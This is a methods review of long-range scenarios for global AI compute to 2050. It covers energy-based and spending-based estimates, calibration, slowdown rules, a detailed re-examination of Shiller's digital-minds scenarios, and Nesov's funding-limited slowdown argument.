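# Scenario modelling of compute growth to 2050: methods, calibration and the effect of slowdown assumptions

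## What goes into a long-range compute scenario

A long-range compute scenario estimates, year by year, how much computing capacity the world will have for artificial intelligence (AI), often to 2050. Modellers start from present capacity, multiply it by assumed growth in inputs such as electricity, chip efficiency and spending, and let that growth slow at some point. They count in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a system performs each second.

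AI forecasters want long-range compute scenarios because developers have so far made models more capable largely by training them with more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that compiles much of the public data on AI hardware, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long, so forecasters need an estimate of that supply. Energy planners need the same estimate converted into electricity demand. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), a data file, covers the capacity and electricity consumption of data centres by region.

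Other people use compute totals to estimate how many AI systems could run at once, by dividing the world's compute by what one system needs. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that one chatbot response takes around 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) FLOP. A world with 10²² FLOP/s in actual use could therefore produce roughly 100 million such responses every second.

### Stock, production and cumulative compute

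People use the word "compute" for several quantities, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures. The stock is all the working compute that exists at a given time, and production is the compute that chipmakers add in a year. Both are capacities, measured in FLOP/s. Cumulative compute is the number of operations performed over a period, measured in FLOP.

Chip production, the stock of chips in service and cumulative compute follow different paths when growth slows. If production levels off, the stock keeps rising until old chips are retired as fast as new ones are added, and cumulative compute rises as long as any chip is running. Faster growth also concentrates cumulative compute in the most recent years. The latest year accounts for about 60% of all operations performed to date when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but about 9% when it grows 10% a year.

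Peak compute is what the chips could do at their rated speed, and delivered compute is what they actually do. Utilisation is delivered compute as a share of peak. It is below 100% because chips are sometimes idle or waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Most public data describe peak compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the chips that the five largest designers have delivered since 2022, reports compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

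### Number formats and sparse ratings

Converting H100e into FLOP/s requires choosing a number format, because a chip's rated speed depends on how many bits each number uses. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles throughput. Common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This change accounts for part of the past growth in FLOP/s, but it leaves little room for further gains of the same kind.

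Chipmakers sometimes also quote a "sparse" speed, which assumes that half the numbers in a model's weights are zeros, arranged in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. This doubles the rated speed, though much real work does not fit the pattern. A "dense" rating assumes no skipping, and Epoch AI defines the H100e by dense 8-bit operations. The table applies different ratings to a single H100 and to 20 million H100e, roughly what chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

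| Rating | One H100 (FLOP/s) | 20 million H100e (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²² |
| 8-bit, dense | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²² |
| 8-bit, sparse | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²² |

The hardware is the same in every row. Two scenarios can thus differ fourfold in their starting point without disagreeing about anything physical.

### The energy route

One way to estimate compute starts from electricity. A watt is one joule per second, so power multiplied by operations per joule gives operations per second:

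peak compute (FLOP/s) = power (W) × energy efficiency (FLOP/J)

delivered compute (FLOP/s) = peak compute × utilisation

An estimate for early 2026 can start from 30 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres running at 10¹² FLOP/J, which gives a peak of 3 × 10¹⁰ W × 10¹² FLOP/J = 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, a working assumption, they deliver about 10²² FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP over a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ FLOP, which the world's AI data centres together could deliver in under three hours.

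The 30 GW figure comes from Epoch AI, which multiplied the number of each type of chip sold through 2025 by its rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. The figure assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time, so it measures capacity rather than actual consumption. The multiplier is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI derived it from one type of server, and its notes on the sales database give the ratio of facility power to chip power as roughly two, which would lower the total to 24 GW. Ostrovsky writes that less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, which is consistent with any multiplier above two.

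Some of the chips sold by December 2025 had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were operating at the end of that year if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. With a one-quarter lag, all the chips sold by December would have been running by the end of March, so 30 GW is a fair figure for early 2026 but somewhat high for the end of 2025.

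The efficiency figure can be checked by dividing the stock by the power. At 8 bits, 4 × 10²² FLOP/s divided by 30 GW is 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J. At 16 bits the result is about 0.7 × 10¹², so the round figure of 10¹² lies between the two. It is also consistent with the efficiency of individual chips. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load, or 1,750 with the 2.5 multiplier, and so performs about 1.1 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. The same calculation gives about 0.6 × 10¹² for the older A100 and 1.7 × 10¹² for the newer B200. On this evidence, the peak figure of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s is accurate to within a factor of two, provided that only dense ratings are used.

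The efficiency and power figures must cover the same equipment. An H100 alone achieves 2.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, and multiplying that by the power of the whole facility would overstate compute 2.5-fold.

### Load factor and power usage effectiveness

Energy planners work with two further ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a site that spent nothing on cooling and other overheads would score 1. The load factor is average power draw as a share of maximum capacity. With these ratios,

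electricity per year (Wh) = capacity of computing equipment (W) × load factor × PUE × 8,760 hours

According to the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), its modellers start with shipments of equipment, especially servers, estimate how heavily it is used, and then add the electricity used by cooling and other auxiliary systems. This gives a projection of electricity use, whereas someone estimating compute starts with electricity and works towards operations.

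PUE is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5, but PUE does not count the non-chip parts of a server as overhead, because they are computing equipment. The AI chips sold through 2025 have a combined rating of about 12 GW. Multiplying that by an illustrative PUE of 1.2 would give about 14 GW for the facilities, less than half of Epoch AI's total.

Load factor and utilisation also differ, since a chip waiting for data still draws power. If the 30 GW of facilities ran at a load factor of 70%, they would consume about 184 terawatt-hours a year, against 263 at full load. Delivered compute would still be 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because the 35% utilisation already accounts for all unused chip capacity. Multiplying by the load factor as well would count idle time twice. A modeller who starts from energy statistics, which record electricity consumed, should instead use the operations delivered per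 joule consumed, which here is 10¹² × 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 5 × 10¹¹.

### The money route

The other way to estimate compute starts from what buyers spend on chips. Spending multiplied by price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) gives a year's production, and the stock builds up from there:

stock at year's end = stock a year earlier + (spending × price-performance) − compute of retired chips

Epoch AI publishes quarterly data on chip spending and the performance bought per dollar, which is enough to calculate compute purchases for three years. The table gives performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying spending by that ratio and dividing by $26,000 gives the number of H100 equivalents (H100e) bought.

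| Year | Chip spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Compute bought (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 120 | 1.09 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.81 | 13.7 |

The purchases add up to 20 million H100e, the same as Epoch AI's count of chips sold. Both figures rest on the same estimates of units sold, so the match confirms the accounting more than the estimates themselves. At dense 8-bit speed the total is 4 × 10²² FLOP/s, a little above the energy-based estimate of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s.

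The table's 2025 row uses an adjusted figure for the GB300, the Nvidia product on which buyers spent most in late 2025. Epoch AI's price-performance series implies that a GB300 is equivalent to almost four H100s, but the quarterly sales records behind Epoch AI's estimate of chip production give 2.5. The higher figure probably reflects the chip's 4-bit speed, so the table uses the lower one to keep everything at 8 bits. Epoch AI finds that a dollar bought 91% more performance in 2025 than in 2024, but rating the GB300 at 8 bits reduces the gain to about 67%.

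Modellers also have to be careful about which spending figures they use. Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies was nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. That is about two and a half times the chip spending in the table, because it also pays for buildings, power equipment and computing unrelated to AI. Chip prices also differ between buyers. Google and Amazon obtain their own designs at roughly manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

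Chip retirement hardly affects the result at present, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its sales totals. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old account for under 3% of all the compute ever sold. At 10% annual growth, they would account for 68%. The assumed lifetime of a chip therefore matters much more in a scenario where growth slows than it does in today's data. With constant production and a four-year life, the stock levels off at four times annual production.

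### How fast compute has grown

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 reached the market after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They saw some signs of further slowing since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

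Sales figures measure a year's production, and the total stock of compute can grow at a different rate. After a surge in sales, the stock can grow faster than sales because the new production is large relative to the earlier stock. Epoch AI estimates that new installations in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, while the stock tripled. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, the two rates converge, with the stock growing 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. A November 2026 listing in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold annual growth in compute capacity, close to these figures. If sales had stopped growing after 2025, the stock would still have risen by about 70% in 2026 and 40% in 2027.

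A single laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's if its share of the total rises. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a roughly 17-fold rise in H100e over two years, or about fourfold a year. Compute rose faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

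A company's compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%, and after that they could grow no faster than total supply. A global scenario that used OpenAI's growth rate would therefore count the company's rising share of compute as growth in total supply.

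### Calibration

Calibration means setting a model's starting values and growth rates to match measured data. The 30 GW and the 2.5-fold growth are calibration choices. The growth rate needs much more care because an error in it compounds over time, while a starting value that is wrong by a factor of two makes every later year wrong by the same factor.

The choice of period alone can produce a large error. An earlier Epoch AI fit to quarterly sales since 2022 gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The newer estimate of 2.5 lies outside that interval because the earlier period included the 2023 surge. An older Epoch AI series, which covers the stock of Nvidia chips since 2019, gives 2.3. Over ten years, annual growth of 3.3-fold, 2.5-fold and 2.3-fold multiplies compute by about 150,000, 9,500 and 4,000 respectively. The interval around a fitted rate reflects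 scatter about the trend in the chosen period and doesn't indicate whether the trend will last. The post-2024 rate seems the better starting point for a projection, because the 2023 surge accompanied the arrival of a new product market and is unlikely to recur in that form. However, this rate rests on less than three years of data.

### Adding growth factors as logarithms

Long projections are easier to follow in logarithms, because growth factors have to be multiplied while their logarithms can be added. The base-10 logarithm of a growth factor gives its size in orders of magnitude, so a factor of 10 is one order. Capital spending at the large cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, a factor of 1.7, or 0.23 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders. These add up to 0.40 orders a year, a factor of 2.5, which matches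 the measured growth in compute sold. The match is encouraging but partly lucky, because capital spending is only a stand-in for chip spending and the 90% interval on price-performance growth runs from 36% to 66%.

The same method works for the energy route. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, or 0.36 orders a year. Energy efficiency accounts for the difference of about 0.15 orders, a factor of 1.4 a year, which matches the improvement of about 40% a year in leading chips.

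For individual machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes growth in leading systems from 2019 to 2025 to chip count and performance per chip, which each grew 1.6-fold a year. Each contributes 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, again giving a total of 0.4.

### The slowdown rule

Adding logarithms also shows why no scenario to 2050 can simply extend the present trend. Growth of 0.40 orders of magnitude a year for 24 years comes to 9.6 orders. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, it would account for 3.5 of them. The other six would have to come from increased power use, which would rise about a millionfold, from 30 gigawatts to more than 30,000 terawatts. The world's power stations now generate about 3.5 terawatts on average.

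Every scenario contains a slowdown rule, which is an assumption about when growth starts to slow, how quickly, and towards what rate or ceiling. The modeller can apply it to total compute or to a single input, such as power or spending, and leave the others on trend. As an illustration, suppose peak compute grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year for four years from early 2026, then by 0.10 a year for twenty years. It gains 1.6 + 2.0 = 3.6 orders of magnitude in total, rising from 3 × 10²² FLOP/s to about 10²⁶ FLOP/s in 2050. Delaying the slowdown by one year replaces a year of 0.10 growth with a year of 0.40 growth, which doubles compute in 2050.

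## The view that chip trends run on and then level off

In the simplest slowdown rule, present trends in chips continue for a chosen number of years and then stop. A modeller starts with one year's chip production and multiplies it each year by the growth in price-performance and in spending. After the chosen date, price-performance and spending stay constant, and the stock of chips levels off a few years later.

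*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Derek Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, works through this method in detail. It estimates how many "digital minds" might exist by 2050, a number limited by the world's compute. The term covers AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious.

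### Why the trends might continue

The argument starts from the long record of improvement in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Their speed has doubled about every 2.5 years for about 15 years. Performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year.

Shiller gives several reasons to expect recent chip trends to continue. Heavy demand for AI chips is only a few years old, so engineers have explored fewer designs than they have for ordinary processors. AI models also cost so much to run that buyers may accept less flexible chips in return for efficiency, as they did when they moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. Chip designers and model developers can also now adapt their work to each other's. Shiller does not expect electricity to be a major limit until compute passes about 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s, even if chips do not become much more efficient.

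A modeller can use this method without knowing what will end the growth. Shiller gives five scenarios that stop it at different dates and levels, and expects them together to cover the reasonable outcomes. This is an advantage if nobody can yet say whether money, power or physics will limit growth first.

### The starting value

Shiller estimates current production from a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025), Huang said in March 2025 that the four largest cloud providers had ordered up to 3.6 million Blackwell chips. Shiller treats this as 3.5 million chips sold, and assumes that they were 75% of Nvidia's output and that Nvidia made 80% of the world's AI compute. These chips would then be 60% of world production, putting the total at 5.8 million Blackwell equivalents a year. Shiller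 rounds this down to 5 million in the text.

All five scenarios start from 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s of production in 2025. Shiller does not show the last step of this calculation, but 5.8 million chips at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each give this figure. This speed per chip is the dense 16-bit rating of the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time. The speeds in Shiller's list of chips are twice as high because they are sparse ratings.

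Several steps in this reasoning are weak. Huang was describing orders, and Reuters reported that they left out Meta, smaller cloud companies and start-ups. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of AI compute at a little over 60%. Huang may also have been counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately. According to Epoch AI, the 6 million Blackwell GPUs he later said had shipped by October 2025 were 3 million chips. If the March figure used the same count, the orders were for only 1.8 million chips.

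These errors happen to cancel. Buyers acquired about 13.7 million H100e in 2025, or 1.4 × 10²² FLOP/s at dense 16-bit speed. This is within about 5% of Shiller's figure, so the starting value is sound if read as a 16-bit number. At 8-bit speed, the starting value and every later total would double.

Shiller also leaves out chips made before 2025, which would have increased the 2025 stock by almost half. But by 2030 they would add only about 5% in the lowest scenario and less than 1% in the middle one, so Shiller is right that the omission matters little.

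### Chip retirement

In Shiller's model every chip works until it is five years old, and a third of the remaining chips then drop out each year. With constant production, the stock levels off at

6 + 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 8 years of production.

Shiller's text gives a multiple of about seven, but the published totals imply almost eight.

The rule assumes that top chips last five to eight years. Epoch AI considers three to six years more likely. With that lifespan, the plateau would equal three to six years of production, and every scenario's final level would fall by 25% to about 60%. The ratios between scenarios would hardly change, since all five use the same rule.

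### The five scenarios

Each scenario combines a multiple for price-performance with a multiple for production, which here means the dollar value of chips the industry can supply in a year. Shiller puts spending on leading AI chips in 2025 at about $100 billion. The spending figures for the two lowest scenarios follow from that base, and Shiller states the others directly.

| Scenario | Price-performance | Production | Chip spending a year |
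|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Conservative | no change | no change | $100 billion |
| Rather Conservative | 2× in 5 years, then 2× in 10 (total 4×) | 3× in 5 years | $300 billion |
| Moderate | 8× in 8 years, then 2× in 5 (total 16×) | 10× by 2032 | $1 trillion |
| Rather Optimistic | 64× in 15 years | 25× in 10 years | $2.5 trillion |
| Highly Optimistic | 16× in 6 years, then 32× in 10 (total 512×) | 50× in 16 years | $5 trillion |

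For comparison, Shiller notes that $2.5 trillion is slightly less than the world spends on passenger vehicles and that $5 trillion is roughly what it spends on information technology.

The dollar figures are probably too low for the production multiples they accompany. According to Epoch AI's sales data, chip spending in 2025 was $196 billion, almost twice Shiller's base. From that base, tenfold production would cost nearly $2 trillion a year, and fiftyfold nearly $10 trillion. A modeller who keeps the dollar figures as spending ceilings would need to roughly halve the production multiples, which would also halve the totals.

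Shiller's published totals, in FLOP/s of peak compute, are:

| Year | Highly Conservative | Rather Conservative | Moderate | Rather Optimistic | Highly Optimistic | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.30 × 10²² | 1.30 × 10²² | 1.30 × 10²² | 1.30 × 10²² | 1.30 × 10²² | 1 |
| 2030 | 7.80 × 10²² | 2.67 × 10²³ | 6.16 × 10²³ | 7.11 × 10²³ | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 14 |
| 2035 | 1.01 × 10²³ | 8.25 × 10²³ | 7.45 × 10²⁴ | 1.93 × 10²⁵ | 2.73 × 10²⁵ | 270 |
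| 2040 | 1.03 × 10²³ | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 2.32 × 10²⁵ | 1.58 × 10²⁶ | 5.03 × 10²⁶ | 4,900 |
| 2045 | 1.03 × 10²³ | 1.89 × 10²⁴ | 3.13 × 10²⁵ | 3.49 × 10²⁶ | 2.37 × 10²⁷ | 23,000 |
| 2050 | 1.03 × 10²³ | 1.99 × 10²⁴ | 3.25 × 10²⁵ | 3.97 × 10²⁶ | 3.11 × 10²⁷ | 30,000 |

The highest scenario is about 14 times the lowest in 2030 and 30,000 times the lowest in 2050. Most of this gap develops between 2030 and 2045, when the optimistic scenarios are still growing and the conservative ones have nearly stopped.

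The Moderate and Rather Optimistic scenarios show how much the totals for 2050 depend on when growth stops. Both begin with production growing about 1.9-fold a year. Their totals differ by only 15% in 2030, so data from the next few years could hardly be used to distinguish them, but by 2050 they differ 12-fold. In the Moderate scenario, spending stops growing in 2032 and improvement in price-performance slows a year later. In the Rather Optimistic scenario, spending grows until 2035 and price-performance keeps improving at its full rate until 2040.

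### Rebuilding the totals

Once growth has stopped for long enough, the stock depends on four numbers:

final stock = starting production × price-performance multiple × production multiple × 8

For the Moderate scenario, this gives 1.3 × 10²² × 16 × 10 × 8, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The published figure is almost twice as high. The table repeats the calculation for all five scenarios, with a small deduction where older, weaker chips are still in use in 2050.

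| Scenario | Stated multiples | 2050 total from stated multiples (FLOP/s) | Published total (FLOP/s) | Published ÷ rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Conservative | 1 × 1 | 1.04 × 10²³ | 1.03 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| Rather Conservative | 4 × 3 | 1.24 × 10²⁴ | 1.99 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 |
| Moderate | 16 × 10 | 1.66 × 10²⁵ | 3.25 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 |
| Rather Optimistic | 64 × 25 | 1.64 × 10²⁶ | 3.97 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 |
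| Highly Optimistic | 512 × 50 | 2.57 × 10²⁷ | 3.11 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 |

Only the Highly Conservative total follows from the stated parameters. The other discrepancies probably come from how Shiller converted doublings into annual growth. One doubling in five years requires growth of 14.9% a year. Dividing 100% by five gives 20%, which over five years multiplies price-performance by 2.5 instead of doubling it. In the Rather Optimistic scenario, the same method turns six doublings in 15 years into growth of 40% a year, which compounds to a factor of 156 rather than 64.

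With growth rates of this kind, the model reproduces the published totals for the Rather Conservative and Rather Optimistic scenarios to within 1%. It also reproduces the Highly Optimistic totals if price-performance grows 67% a year for six years and then 40% a year for ten. For the Moderate scenario, the same method gives 3.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s for 2050, close to the published figure, but its 2030 total is about 10% too high, so some other parameter must differ from the description.

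The rebuilt totals follow the scenarios as Shiller describes them. Three doublings in eight years amount to growth of 30% a year, the historical trend Shiller cites, but the published Moderate figures require about 38%. That faster pace is not implausible, since Epoch AI's more recent estimate for price-performance growth is 49% a year. But if the Moderate scenario means eight more years of the 30% trend, the figure for 2050 is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The correction narrows the overall spread only slightly, from 30,000-fold to about 25,000-fold.

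### Comparison with present growth

Although the method is meant to let trends continue, production in all five scenarios grows more slowly from the start than the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. In the published figures, it initially grows about 2.1-fold a year in the Highly Optimistic scenario and 1.9-fold in the Moderate one. Shiller also cites an estimate that Nvidia's capacity doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year, which is faster than in any of the scenarios.

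If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year from Shiller's starting value, the stock would reach 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2030, twice the Highly Optimistic figure. The scenarios therefore do not cover the simplest near-term possibility, that this growth rate continues for five years.

Spending is also ahead of the scenarios. Epoch AI reports that AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If chips account for two-fifths of that, the same share as in the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2025, buyers now spend around $400 billion a year on chips. Starting from Shiller's $100 billion base, the Moderate scenario reaches only about $140 billion in 2026.

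A low opening growth rate makes the 2030 totals too low but may not affect the 2050 totals. Under this slowdown rule, the final stock depends on the multiples that price-performance and production eventually reach. If production reaches ten times its starting level in 2028 instead of 2032 and then stops growing, the 2050 total stays the same. Faster growth today raises the long-run total only if the modeller also takes it as a reason to set higher ceilings.

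### From compute to numbers of digital minds

Shiller converts compute into the number of digital minds that could be active at one moment:

active minds = total compute × share used for digital minds ÷ compute per mind

The share ranges from 0.001% to 10% of peak compute. The low end would apply if digital minds were a niche product, perhaps supervising specialised tools that do most tasks. The high end would apply if copying the functions of the human brain were one of the best routes to general AI. Shiller considers 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible, and concedes that the limits of the full range "aren't particularly principled".

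The share applies to peak compute, so it also has to account for idle time and inefficiency. At 35% utilisation, 10% of peak compute is 29% of the operations chips actually perform.

Shiller uses both brains and language models as benchmarks for compute per mind. Shiller puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 review of brain estimates, and the parts that matter for thought at perhaps a tenth of that. For language models, Shiller assumes that one second of mental activity means processing 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations per model parameter, so Llama-2 7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, needs 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

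Two other benchmarks contain errors. By the same formula, Llama-3 405B, with 405 billion parameters, needs 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but Shiller gives 8 × 10¹⁴. The estimate for a mouse brain is 10¹² FLOP/s in the text and 7 × 10¹³ in the accompanying table. Neither error affects the results below, which use the human brain and Llama-2 7B. For the Moderate scenario in 2050, Shiller's published compute total gives these numbers of active minds:

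| Compute per mind | 0.001% of compute | 0.1% of compute | 10% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 325,000 | 33 million | 3.3 billion |
| Llama-2 7B (1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s) | 230 million | 23 billion | 2.3 trillion |

Shiller's intermediate range for 2050 runs from about 3 million to 20 billion, with shares of 0.01% and 0.1%. Using the rebuilt compute total would halve both figures.

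Across all five scenarios, estimates for 2050 range from about 1,000 active minds to 220 trillion, a span of 11.3 orders of magnitude. The compute scenarios contribute 4.5 of these, the share 4 and the compute per mind 2.9. Measured this way, more than half of the uncertainty would remain even if someone could predict the world's compute exactly.

The number of minds that exist could also be much larger than the number active at once. Shiller expects a virtual friend, an AI companion for conversation, to run for about six hours a week. If users spread their conversations evenly over the week, the computing capacity to run one mind at a time could support 28 virtual friends.

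Shiller compares these capacities with a separate forecast of demand. The forecast estimates, for each possible use of digital minds, when products will appear, how many people might want them and how quickly they will adopt them. The median forecast for 2050 is 1.3 billion digital minds. A high estimate, which assumes that every use reaches its 97.5th percentile at once, is 91 billion. Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit and that people's interest in digital minds will matter more.

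That conclusion holds in most of the scenarios. Running 1.3 billion minds continuously would take 0.006% of the Moderate total if each needs as much compute as Llama-2 7B, and about 4% if each needs as much as a human brain. The exception is if chip production never grows and each mind needs as much compute as a human brain. Running the median number of minds continuously would then take 13 times the available compute, and running each for only six hours a week would still take almost half of it.

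### Scenarios without probabilities

The method's main strength is that anyone can check it. Shiller states the starting value, the multiples and the dates, so a reader can find the faulty conversion of doublings, correct it, and substitute a better figure for chip life or spending. Such a twofold error could be much harder to find in a more elaborate model. The five widely spaced scenarios also discourage false precision, and Shiller advises against putting much weight on any one of them.

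The stopping dates and ceilings are matters of judgement. Shiller argues that progress could continue for at least another decade, but offers no evidence that price-performance would stop improving in 2038, as in the Moderate scenario, rather than in 2034 or 2045. The scenarios are also not assigned probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the Highly Optimistic total has a one-in-five or a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reached.

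The lack of probabilities for the scenarios matters most when calculating an expected value. If each scenario had a 20% chance, the mean total for 2050 would be 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, about 22 times the Moderate figure, and the Highly Optimistic scenario would account for 88% of it. Even at a 5% chance, that scenario would contribute 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, almost five times the Moderate total. The median depends much less on the extremes, but calculating it also requires probabilities. Readers may take the middle scenario as the median because it is named "Moderate", though Shiller does not say that it is.

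Shiller does use probabilities in the demand forecast, which draws its inputs at random from stated distributions and reports medians and percentiles. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts for probabilistic forecasts of whether and how digital minds would develop. The survey defined digital minds more narrowly, as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Expert probabilities are also judgements, but they indicate how much weight to give each outcome, and others can score them later. A modeller could likewise replace the five fixed stopping dates with a distribution.

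Another limitation is that price-performance and production always rise together from one scenario to the next, though in reality they could diverge. Combining the 64-fold price-performance gain of the Rather Optimistic scenario with the threefold production growth of the Rather Conservative one gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, close to the rebuilt Moderate total. A world with rapid technical progress and modest spending could therefore have about as much compute as one with slower progress and $1 trillion a year in chip purchases.

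Shiller acknowledges how speculative the exercise is, and expects current trends to be a fair guide to 2030 but an increasingly poor one after that. FLOP/s is an imperfect measure of useful computing because it does not account for memory speed and counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally. Counting only data-centre chips may miss AI that runs on phones and other devices.

Shiller also describes the scenarios as lower bounds, because they leave out sudden technical breakthroughs and the possibility that AI will speed up chip design. This is reasonable for the near-term totals, which are already low compared with present growth. It is harder to defend for 2050, because shorter chip lives or a lower limit on spending could each halve the total without any change in the technology.

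## The view that money or supply will slow growth soon

Shiller's scenarios set a date for the end of growth without giving a cause. Other forecasters start from a cause: how much one company can pay for a training system, how long it takes to build data centres and power plants, or how many chips factories can make. They all expect growth to slow markedly by about 2030 but continue at a lower rate, and the total for 2050 depends heavily on that rate.

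### Funding

In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) compared the systems that developers use to train their largest models, counting all the chips that work on one model at the same time as one system. The speeds are 16-bit ratings, and the costs include buildings, networking and power equipment.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
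| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, on trend | not specified | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Nesov splits this growth into spending and price-performance. Between 2024 and 2026 the cost of a system grows 2.35-fold a year and speed per dollar grows 1.42-fold a year. Together these give growth of 3.3-fold a year, which is below the four-year average of 3.55 because growth was faster from 2022 to 2024.

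Spending cannot keep growing at its current pace for long. If it grows 2.35-fold a year, a 2028 system will cost $140 billion, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which probably no company could raise unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, growth in compute will come only from better price-performance and will drop to 1.4-fold a year. A 2,000-fold increase in compute, which takes six years at the old rate, would then take over 22 years, from 2028 to about 2050.

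The argument therefore depends on how much revenue AI generates. Nesov estimated from today's technology giants that a product mildly useful to everyone can bring in about $100 billion a year. If AI could do a good part of the world's paid work, the market would be worth tens of trillions of dollars, and $770 billion would no longer be an absurd price. Nesov did not particularly expect the slow path but could not rule it out.

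One reason for doubt about returns was a shortage of text. Nesov estimated that a model trained on the 2028 system might need 1,400 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, while developers of recent models had disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion. Another reason for doubt was that training models to reason might only bring out abilities they already had, but models have since improved by much more than that would suggest.

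### The reply from the supply side

A commenter on the post preferred to start from the chips:

growth in a training system's compute = growth in chip area produced × growth in speed per unit of area × growth in the system's share of all chips

The commenter put these factors at 1.65, 1.35 and 1.5 for the following three years. Their product is 3.3, close to Nesov's figure. The share has to stop rising later. Chip area might then grow 1.3-fold a year, because manufacturers would have to build new factories, and speed per unit of area might grow 1.2-fold. Together these would give growth of 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold.

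Over 22 years, growth of 1.4-fold a year multiplies compute by about 1,600, and growth of 1.56-fold a year multiplies it by about 18,000, an 11-fold difference. Extending the fast growth of the 2020s by two and a half years would make the same difference.

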